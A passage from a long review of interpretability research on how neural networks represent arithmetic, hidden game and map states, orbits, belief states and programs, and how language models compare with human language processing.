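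The model also uses its features for one-digit sums outside arithmetic problems, whenever adding helps it predict the next token. The feature for 6 and 9 became active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that started at minute 6 and took about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. The citation doesn't contain an addition problem, so a store of memorised problems would not be much use there.

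The whole process can be more than a lookup even if 6 + 9 is a table entry. There are only a hundred sums of two single digits, but they can help the model add any pair of numbers, whether in an arithmetic problem or a list of references, provided it can identify which digits to add.

### The same neurons in words, code and calendars

Nikankin and colleagues had tested only problems written in bare symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem appears as symbols, as a word problem or as a line of Python code. They used three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much the answer depended on them, then kept those that ranked highly in all three forms.

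In the largest model, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough for nearly normal addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced the activity of every other neuron in those layers with its average. Removing only the shared neurons damaged the model badly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because by those layers the successful run is already producing the right answer, and copying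 its neurons copies much of that answer. But it does show that the model uses these neurons in the same way whatever the form of the question.

The neurons' rules varied more across the three forms than the set of neurons did. For addition, only 53.9% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three forms, and for the other operations only 20% to 25% did. Partial agreement was much higher, which suggests that many neurons gained or lost one of several labels. Some of these changes may come from the labelling method, because a neuron gets a label when its activity matches a rule beyond a fixed threshold.

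In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though language models represent the months as a circle of 12, which it could turn to get the answer, as the small networks do in clock arithmetic.

The researchers showed this by moving activity between problems. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with February, and activity from the question about August made it complete a plain sum with 14. Activity from two questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15, produced different numbers when moved into a sum. When the model named the wrong month, its activity still produced the correct total in a sum 63% of the time. For example, when asked for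 the month twenty months after October, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the shared mechanism to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feed-forward part. The model uses them for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the total on a circle of a different length: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The researchers call this base-10 addition because all these lengths suit decimal numbers, but the model doesn't add digit by digit. The researchers could also change its answers by setting the circles to another total. They had to make the change ten times as strong as the normal signal, so the model probably uses other information too.

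This method is closer to what a person might do than the small networks' method is. Someone who doesn't want to count on their fingers may well turn August into 8, add 6 and subtract 12. But the model adds 8 and 6 in a way that is nothing like how people do it.

### Whether the studies disagree

Much of the difference between explaining addition as a bag of heuristics and explaining it as trigonometry is in how researchers describe a neuron. For example, a neuron might be active whenever the total ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave with a period of 10, because its activity rises and falls once every ten numbers. In Claude it would look like a feature for totals ending in 5. The studies by Nikankin and colleagues and by Kantamneni and Tegmark both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that most of the computation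 happens in the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model.

The descriptions also explain different parts of the process. A list of heuristics shows which answers each neuron promotes, but a neuron that promotes totals ending in 5 must get information about the total's last digit from somewhere. The circles suggest a source for that information. They don't explain how the model turns several angles into one written number, but neurons that each promote a family of answers would do that well. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly describes what people call the addition circuit in Llama as several calculations running side by side, each ambiguous alone, that together determine one answer.

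Nikankin and colleagues, however, think the waves are only part of a larger and less orderly mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's figures are consistent with this, since their formula for the important neurons in GPT-J achieves only about 75% of the performance of the real activity. Their tests also covered sums of small numbers. When they tried the helix on multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving a simple equation, it did worse than a summary that assumed nothing about circles. The model's method is probably more orderly for small sums than for arithmetic in general.

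Each of the three views about what networks learn fits part of this mechanism. The entry for 6 and 9 is storage, and "near 36 plus near 60" is close to interpolation. Turning a circle by two angles is calculation, and it works for pairs of numbers the model has never seen together. The model needs both the table entry and the rough estimate to get 95, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network the memorised table and the circles competed to produce the answer.

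No study has found a network using the school method, in which the tens can't be added until the carry is known. Claude computes the sum's rough size and its last digit at the same time, along separate paths, and Llama still added correctly after researchers deleted what looked like a carry. The clearest match with human addition is the memorised table of one-digit sums. For addition in a single pass, the evidence suggests that networks use their own method, which overlaps with the human one in one step. But columns and carrying may not have been the process behind the training data, since calculators and spreadsheets probably produced many of the sums on the web.

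The way these models read numbers may explain why they don't carry. All the Llama and Pythia models in these studies, and GPT-J, read a number such as 36 as a single token, so the digits are not separate when the calculation starts. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read one digit at a time might work differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark give Google's Gemma 2 9B as an example of a model that must do something extra to put the digits together. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained from scratch to add, the way the text was divided into tokens determined whether the circular patterns appeared. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the kind of representation a model learned varied at random with the training procedure.

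## Hidden states in games, maps, orbits and programs

Nobody knows exactly what process produced the sums in a language model's training text, so it is hard to tell whether a model has recovered it. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the process themselves. They write a program that plays a game or simulates a planet's orbit, train a network only on the program's outputs, and then look for parts of the program inside the network.

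Such a program tracks a state, like the position on a game board, and has rules that change the state and determine what can happen next. The state is hidden when the outputs don't show it directly. A network may recover the state without applying the rules as the program does. For example, the transformers that combined shuffles in pairs found the right arrangement of the objects without performing the shuffles one after another.

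### A board the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with four discs in the centre at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens at F4, for example, the white disc at E4 lies between F4 and the black disc at D4, so it turns black. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying variants of the game, defines each variant by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. The written record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, not the starting board or either rule.

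Li and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million such lists, from games in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones. Each square was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours. In new games, the move the network ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check for memorising, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. In games with the missing opening, which the new network could not have memorised, its highest-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

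They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A non-linear probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this board information, they changed its activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves per case from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have been recalling how games with those boards usually continue.

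Linear probes did much worse, misreading more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the probes were trained to predict each disc's colour, while the network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. No linear probe can compute this from the disc's owner and the player to move, for the same reason that a single unit can't compute "exactly one input is 1". Using the "mine" and "yours" labels, the researchers could edit the network's record of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activity. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02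 when they erased a disc.

Part of the board is easy to guess without knowing how discs change colour, since a disc often still belongs to whoever played it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a summary that records who played on each square and when, but ignores colour changes. It concludes that the claim about a hidden board holds most strongly when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

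### Many local rules in place of one

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes the Othello work as evidence that language models can learn a system's rules instead of memorising patterns. The evidence about rules is more mixed than the evidence about the board. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that the network would need 60 layers to do this, one for each move in the longest game, and it has eight.

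In 2024, another group of researchers examined single neurons and found what looked like a large collection of local rules. One neuron became active when the latest move was A4 and B4 and C4 already had discs on them. It pushed the network's internal board towards the opponent owning B4, C4 and D4. This is correct if the move at A4 has just captured the discs on B4 and C4, but the neuron became active regardless of who had owned them. Later layers usually corrected its errors. The neuron covered only these squares, so the network needed other neurons to handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

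The results for legal moves were similar. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of trapped discs make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, the researchers found a neuron in the later layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly, either alone or together with other patterns that allow the same move. Switching these neurons off usually reduced the probability of the matching move. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also had a more compact procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to search for such neurons.

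Late in the game, when few squares are empty, the network may be able to find the legal moves with a simpler test that doesn't need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it often computed the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board became correct. The internal board still mattered, though, because editing it late in the game changed the moves as expected.

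The error rate of 0.01% also counts only the network's first choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the network gave to all illegal moves and found that the total rose during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. They could tell from the network's activity whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke, but left open whether the network uses this information.

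### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Checking one move at a time can make a network look better than it is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it ignores the state of the board.

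They propose a stricter test based on automata theory. Two states are different only if some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. So if two sequences lead to the same state, a network that has recovered the states should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should accept some continuations after only one of them. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every token in it a probability above 1%.

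They applied this to taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A probe correctly identified the current intersection from the first model's activity 91% of the time.

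The stricter tests gave much lower scores. The table also shows results for simulated detours, in which the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns.

| Training routes | Treats two ways of reaching a place alike (1 is perfect) | Tells different places apart (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
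| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. Their procedure used real streets unless a route required a new one. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When they drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate, it was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

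Training partly explains the low scores of the models trained on shortest routes, because it never rewarded them for giving probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 is harder to explain this way, because its training data included all kinds of turns. Yet this model handled detours very well, even though its map contained impossible streets. A network can evidently be useful in unfamiliar situations without having a consistent map.

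Some of the failure may come from the models having too few layers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses a 48-layer model on the same benchmark, with about as many weights as the original 12-layer shortest-route model. It reports that extra depth helped substantially and extra width hardly helped. This fits the argument that a transformer with few layers can't follow a long sequence one step at a time. The paper also changed the test trips to avoid ones that needed longer planning than the training routes, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

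When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Othello, the network trained on random games did well and made almost no illegal moves after forced detours. A network trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that two openings led to the same board, and it often made illegal moves after detours. The researchers found similar inconsistency in language models trained on ordinary text. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about where three people were sitting, but when given two sets of clues that meant the same thing, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

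### Orbits and the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. This was enough to predict where they would be, but it didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between two bodies,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also explains falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would arrive at Newton's law.

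*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* used Newton's law of gravity to simulate 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. The transformer was then trained a little further to output the force on each planet, using only 1% of the true forces in our solar system. This should have been easy if it already used Newton's law, but its force predictions were poor.

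The researchers repeated the test on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the forces the network predicted. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

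That comparison was a little unfair, because the network had to infer the masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. Jupiter, the heaviest planet in our solar system, moves the sun by only about 0.005 of the distance between the earth and the sun, and the network recorded positions to the nearest 0.014 of that distance. So it had little chance of inferring the planets' masses. But this doesn't explain the missing distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

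Vafa and colleagues used the same approach for Othello. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few labelled games and checked whether different move lists that led to the same board got the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better than one starting from random weights (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). In another test, when networks predicted the wrong board, it often had the same legal moves as the true one. The researchers concluded that the networks keep enough of the board to choose a legal move and don't readily use the rest. This is consistent with the probe results, because the probes learned from far more examples and could pick out information that a network tends not to use when it learns a new task.

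### What a longer memory does to an orbit

Replying to the orbit study in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network represented positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and before training, neighbouring tokens had no more in common than distant ones. The trained network had learned their order only roughly, so a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clusters in its internal map. The network could hardly apply a law that depends on distance, because this map didn't give it reliable distances.

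Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits well, but the quantities they represented internally depended on how many earlier positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

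The reason is easy to see from a standard way of calculating an orbit in small steps:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet orbits the sun, which is at (0, 0), on a circle of radius 1, in units where gravity at that distance causes an acceleration of 1. One time step of 0.2 ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987), and it is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line at the same speed, it would next be at (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it towards the sun, which takes 0.04 off the first coordinate and gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987). A network that sees only two positions needs something equivalent to the force to bend the path correctly. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

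The program that made these orbits used Newton's law step by step, so the network with the short memory comes closer to the generating process. But the network with the long memory made smaller errors over long predictions, because an ellipse based on many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's method when the network had enough data in its memory to use it. The evidence comes only from probes, however, so it doesn't establish that either network uses the quantities researchers can read from it.

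### Why the best predictor tracks beliefs

The moves in an Othello game determine the board, but in most processes an observer can never be sure of the state, which changes what a good predictor has to do.

Suppose someone repeatedly tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. After each toss, there is a 10% chance that the person swaps coins. The process is always in one of two states, A or B, but an observer who hears only the results can only have a belief, which here means the probability that the next toss will use coin A.

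The belief starts at 0.5. If the first toss is heads, the probability that it came from coin A is

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The person may then swap coins, so the probability that the next toss uses coin A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The probability of heads on that toss is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. Repeating the calculation after each toss gives the following table.

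| Results so far | Belief that the next coin is A | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A program that ran the process would hold one coin at a time and predict heads with a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. Since its coin would be independent of the real one, its average loss would be 1.32 bits per toss, worse than the 1 bit from always predicting 0.5. Tracking beliefs brings the average loss below 1 bit, but never below 0.72, the loss for someone who can see the coin. The best prediction requires the rules of the process, because the 80%, 20% and 10% all enter the calculation. But the predictor uses those rules to infer the state, which the process doesn't do, and it needs many possible beliefs even though the process has only two states.

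The same method works for any number of states. Let η list the current probability of each state, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a grid of the chances of moving from each state to every state, including itself, while producing the output x. The new belief is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries. For the first toss above, ηT⁽ˣ⁾ is (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26).

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these beliefs in small transformers. One of their processes had three states and three possible outputs. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For this process, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear probe found the same pattern in the network's activity. The pattern emerged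 gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the probe to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they matched the activity with the wrong beliefs.

Another process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the network needs to remember the first bit only to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the network represented different beliefs about the process's hidden state differently, even when they led to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between its representations matched distances between the beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and matched differences in the next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, none of which contained them all.

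Shai and colleagues apply the same idea to board games, where the moves determine the board exactly, so the belief is the board itself. This would explain why the Othello network represents the board. But their own networks were very small, and they didn't test how the networks updated their beliefs or whether the networks used the beliefs that the probe found.

### Beliefs that can be read but not used

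*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the original three-state network and first found a negative result. The ordinary probe recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the network's activity along the probe's directions barely affected its predictions.

They explain this from how such a probe works. Along each independent direction in the network's activity, the probe's weight is

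weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the activity + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has no penalty, so λ is 0. Suppose the activity hardly varies along one direction, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Its weight is 10. Another direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.5, although it carries a far larger signal. If λ/n is 0.01, the first weight falls to about 0.1 and the second hardly changes.

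With a suitable penalty, the probe read the beliefs slightly less accurately, but changing the activity along its directions moved the predictions almost exactly as the theory required. The resulting error fell from 0.214 to 0.002, about as low as when the researchers searched directly for directions that control the output. They chose the penalty that gave the best result, which favored the probe. Even so, the experiment extends Shai and colleagues' finding that a probe can read the network's beliefs by giving evidence that the network uses them.

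The network may not update these beliefs one token at a time, the way the coin example did. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studies how attention builds the beliefs by moving information between tokens. According to Cao and colleagues, later work on this process found that attention adds up small corrections from each earlier token. That would be another case of a network computing the right state by its own method.

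Newer studies set stricter conditions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) requires that a proposed set of states predict how the process moves between them in new data, and that changing a state have the expected effect. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the work to agents that influence one another and compares its edits with unrelated ones.

Large language models can do something similar without any training on the process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompts Qwen3.5-9B with a long sequence from a process of this kind and finds the matching beliefs in the model's activity. For all but one type of process, the activity contained more information about the beliefs than the correct next-token probabilities did. But such prompts are very unlike ordinary text, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that success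 on purely artificial sequences doesn't guarantee that models track beliefs in natural language. It proposes a test in which a hidden variable with eight values, arranged in a ring, influences text that otherwise looks normal.

### Programs and the states they pass through

A computer program passes through hidden states as it runs. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and leaves or picks up markers. Each program has six to ten commands. Each training text showed five starting grids and the resulting grids, followed by the program, but never the intermediate grids.

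As with the page of hashes, the network couldn't repeat the steps that produced the data. The researchers picked a program and ran it on five starting grids to get the final ones, while the network had to work back from the grids to a program. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs produced the right final grid in all five cases.

As the network wrote a program, Jin and Rinard used probes to read where the robot would be at that point, which way it would be facing and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. A linear probe had a combined accuracy of 63.2%, and the most complex probe reached 82.3%. These scores rose with the network's ability to write correct programs. The network couldn't have recalled every state from its training programs, because it also handled programs shorter than any it had seen.

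To check that the probes weren't carrying out stored commands themselves, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. For example, "move" might now turn the robot and "turn right" might move it. If the network only stored the commands, probes trained on the new meanings should be as accurate as those trained on the original meanings. They were less accurate, so the network's activity must contain something specific to the original meanings.

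The probes could also predict the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, but this is weak evidence of planning because assuming that the state would stay the same was right 75.6% of the time. For one command ahead, the probes did worse than this assumption, with 79.2% against 83.9%. The programs also had no loops or conditions, and nobody edited the network's activity to see whether its programs would change. The evidence for a hidden state is therefore weaker here than in Othello.

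### Numbers written as words

In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, a 2026 conference paper, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained small language models on numbers from zero to two million, written in English words, and varied how likely each number was. Each model saw a sample the size of 10% of the numbers and had to work out the probabilities of the rest. They measured the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

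When every number was equally likely, the divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.004 during training. The models also did well when larger numbers were steadily more likely. In two further tests, the probability of a number x was proportional to

1 + sin(2πx/T)

which rises and falls once every T numbers. With T = 10, the probability depends only on the last digit, which a model can usually get from the last word. The divergence fell from 0.427 to 0.007. With T = 3, it depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3, and the divergence rose slightly, from 0.688 to 0.732. The model gave roughly the same probability to numbers with different remainders, although some should have been about 14 times as likely as others.

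The rule for T = 3 is short. Since 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, one can ignore the words for them and add up the rest. "One hundred and twelve" gives 1 + 12 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does 112. But changing almost any word can change the remainder, so knowing the remainders of similar numbers doesn't help much. This makes the task much like the noisy odd-or-even problem, which networks find very hard to learn. Small transformers have learned to work with remainders in clock arithmetic, but their training data repeated each sum many times with a definite answer. Here the model had to learn the rule from small differences in how often numbers appeared.

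The models also gave too much probability to "one" and other short numbers that often appear inside longer ones. This mistake looks more like a result of surface statistics, because it has nothing to do with how the researchers chose the numbers.

### State recovered, rule recovered, or neither

The table sorts these results by how much of the generating process the network recovered. "Readable" means a probe found something but nobody showed the network uses it.

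| Process | State | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Recovered, and editing it changes the moves | Mostly replaced by many local rules |
| Othello, championship games | Readable, but inconsistent | Not recovered |
| Taxi routes, shortest paths | Readable, but inconsistent | Not recovered |
| Taxi routes, random walks | Readable, with some inconsistency | Largely recovered, with impossible streets |
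| Orbits, positions as tokens | Positions only roughly recovered | Not recovered |
| Orbits, two past positions | Given in the input | Force readable |
| Orbits, 100 past positions | Ellipse readable | Probably replaced by fitting an ellipse |
| Three-state process | Beliefs recovered, and editing them changes predictions | Probably replaced by adding up corrections |
| Karel programs | Partly readable | Partly readable |
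| Numbers, repeating every 10 | None needed | Recovered |
| Numbers, repeating every 3 | Not recovered | Not recovered |

Networks recovered more of the process when their training data came from random moves. Vafa and colleagues noticed this in both Othello and the taxi routes. A random game visits positions that a champion would avoid, and a random walk reaches the same corner from every side, so a network has to handle many different histories that lead to the same state. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random data was also far more plentiful. The Othello network trained on 20 million random games, against about 110,000 championship games. But the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The taxi model trained on altered distances had 31 million routes and was the same size as the random-walk model, yet it did no better under detours than the one trained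 on 2.9 million.

Human text is more like championship games than random ones, because people write with a purpose and leave out most of what they could have said. A language model has far more training data than any of these networks had, but that data rarely includes what would follow from a sentence that nobody had a reason to write.

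## Language models compared with human language processing

When a model is trained on human text, the process behind its training data is how people produce language. Researchers can't look up that process the way they can look up the rules of Othello, so they compare language models with what they can measure in people. They ask people to judge sentences, time how long readers look at each word, record brain activity and follow how children learn language.

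A language model might resemble a person in what it has learned, how it processes a sentence from moment to moment, or how it learned what it knows. One kind of resemblance doesn't guarantee the others. For example, two people may both know that French adjectives agree with their nouns, even if one grew up speaking French and the other learned the rule from a textbook and still has to think about it.

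### What models know about grammar

In 1957, Chomsky argued that statistics could not explain grammar. He pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but the same words in reverse order are not. Presumably nobody had ever said either sequence, so he expected any statistical model to treat them alike.

Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, review how far language models have since come. They first explain why one can't test a model's grammar just by checking which of any two sentences it gives a higher probability. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, makes "Snails died the old" about 64 times as probable as "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only one word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that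 has learned verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A program that only counted which words follow the previous three would have to predict the verb from "to the cabinet", which doesn't show that the subject is plural.

GPT-2 preferred the right verb in every test sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular one. People choose the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time. Other tests were too easy. On one popular collection of paired sentences, a simple model that counts word sequences did surprisingly well.

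Some linguists object that people have a perfect underlying knowledge of grammar, which their slips hide, while a network has only its error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers observe only performance in people too, and infer the underlying knowledge to explain it. They also reject the comparison of networks to clay, which can take the shape of a human body without revealing anything about anatomy. They think language models are informative about how people could learn and process language, but aren't a complete theory of it and haven't made linguistic theory obsolete.

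These tests examine what a model has learned. They rule out the crudest tables of word sequences, but a model could choose the right verb by many procedures, including ones that use only the linear format Klein describes.

### Why aeroplanes have wings

Knowledge of concepts raises the same question. Aeroplanes have wings and passengers, but only the wings are part of what it is to be an aeroplane. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and his colleagues call having wings a principled property and having passengers a statistical one. English grammar doesn't mark the difference, and some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn it from associations between words.

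Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, used 208 statements to test a distinction between two kinds of property. They asked 84 Americans to rate each statement from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Aeroplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and its rating fell only to 2.6 when the statement began "Because they are aeroplanes". The same change lowered the rating for having passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. The difference between the two kinds of property remained after the researchers allowed for how common each property was.

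They then tested six older models, including GPT-2, by measuring how similar each model's representation of a thing was to its representation of the property. Principled properties scored higher, but almost all of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common the properties were. These models had apparently learned little beyond how common each property is, for example that nearly all aeroplanes have wings. The researchers questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly. GPT-3.5 barely made the distinction, but GPT-4 made it clearly. The correlation with people's judgements was between 0.21 and 0.28 for the older models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

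Hu and colleagues conclude that it is possible in principle to learn the distinction from language alone. They may be right, but the comparison varies the method as well as the models, and OpenAI had trained the two newer models to answer questions as well as to predict text. The researchers think it unlikely that people learn the distinction in the same way, because people also have experience of seeing things such as aeroplanes.

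### Surprisal and reading times

To compare processing from moment to moment, researchers need something they can measure at each word. For a model, they usually use surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the words before it)

Surprisal is the same quantity as the penalty in training, measured in bits. Suppose someone reads "He spread the warm bread with" and gives "butter" a probability of 1/2 and "socks" a probability of one in a million. The surprisal is 1 bit for "butter" and about 20 bits for "socks". In a 1980 experiment, endings like "socks" produced a distinctive electrical response in the brain within a few hundred milliseconds.

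People also look longer at surprising words. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites research finding that the relation is roughly logarithmic, so each halving of a word's probability adds about the same amount of time. If a model's word probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, its surprisals should predict where the reader slows down.

Beyond a certain point, surprisals from larger models fitted human reading times less well, even though the models were better at predicting text. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cites a finding that the fit is best after about two billion tokens of training, less than 1% of what Pythia 2.8B, a small model by current standards, was trained on. It also cites a more recent claim that models resembling simple counters of word sequences fit best.

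The explanation in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) is that models now predict the next word much better than people do, because they remember more. They remember more of their training text. Suppose a book introduces a mathematician called Paul, and a typical reader gives the surname "Erdős" a chance of one in a thousand, or about 10 bits of surprisal. A model that has seen the name many times in training may give it a chance of one half, or 1 bit. If each bit added 4 milliseconds to reading time, the model would predict a delay of 4 milliseconds when the reader's delay is 40. Models also remember more of the current text, and can use the exact wording of a sentence thousands of words back. Another study, cited in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, found that limiting how far back a model can look makes it more human-like.

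This is good evidence that predicting text and reading it are different tasks, as Yudkowsky argued. Early in training, a model becomes more like a human reader as it gets better at predicting text. Later, better prediction no longer makes it more like a reader, and training rewards only prediction. This is weaker evidence that models and people process sentences differently, because two systems could use the same procedure and differ only in how much they remember. Both 2026 papers also cite work that finds large models human-like internally. If they are, their final probabilities may exaggerate the difference.

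Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* describes the work of Richard Lewis, a psychologist and linguist at the University of Michigan. Lewis studies how a transformer's attention retrieves earlier words and uses the pattern to predict how long people's eyes will stay on each word. In "The problem in the classrooms were solved by", the only possible subject is "problem", but readers slow down because the plural verb seems to go with "classrooms". A transformer's attention is divided between the two nouns at the point where readers slow down.

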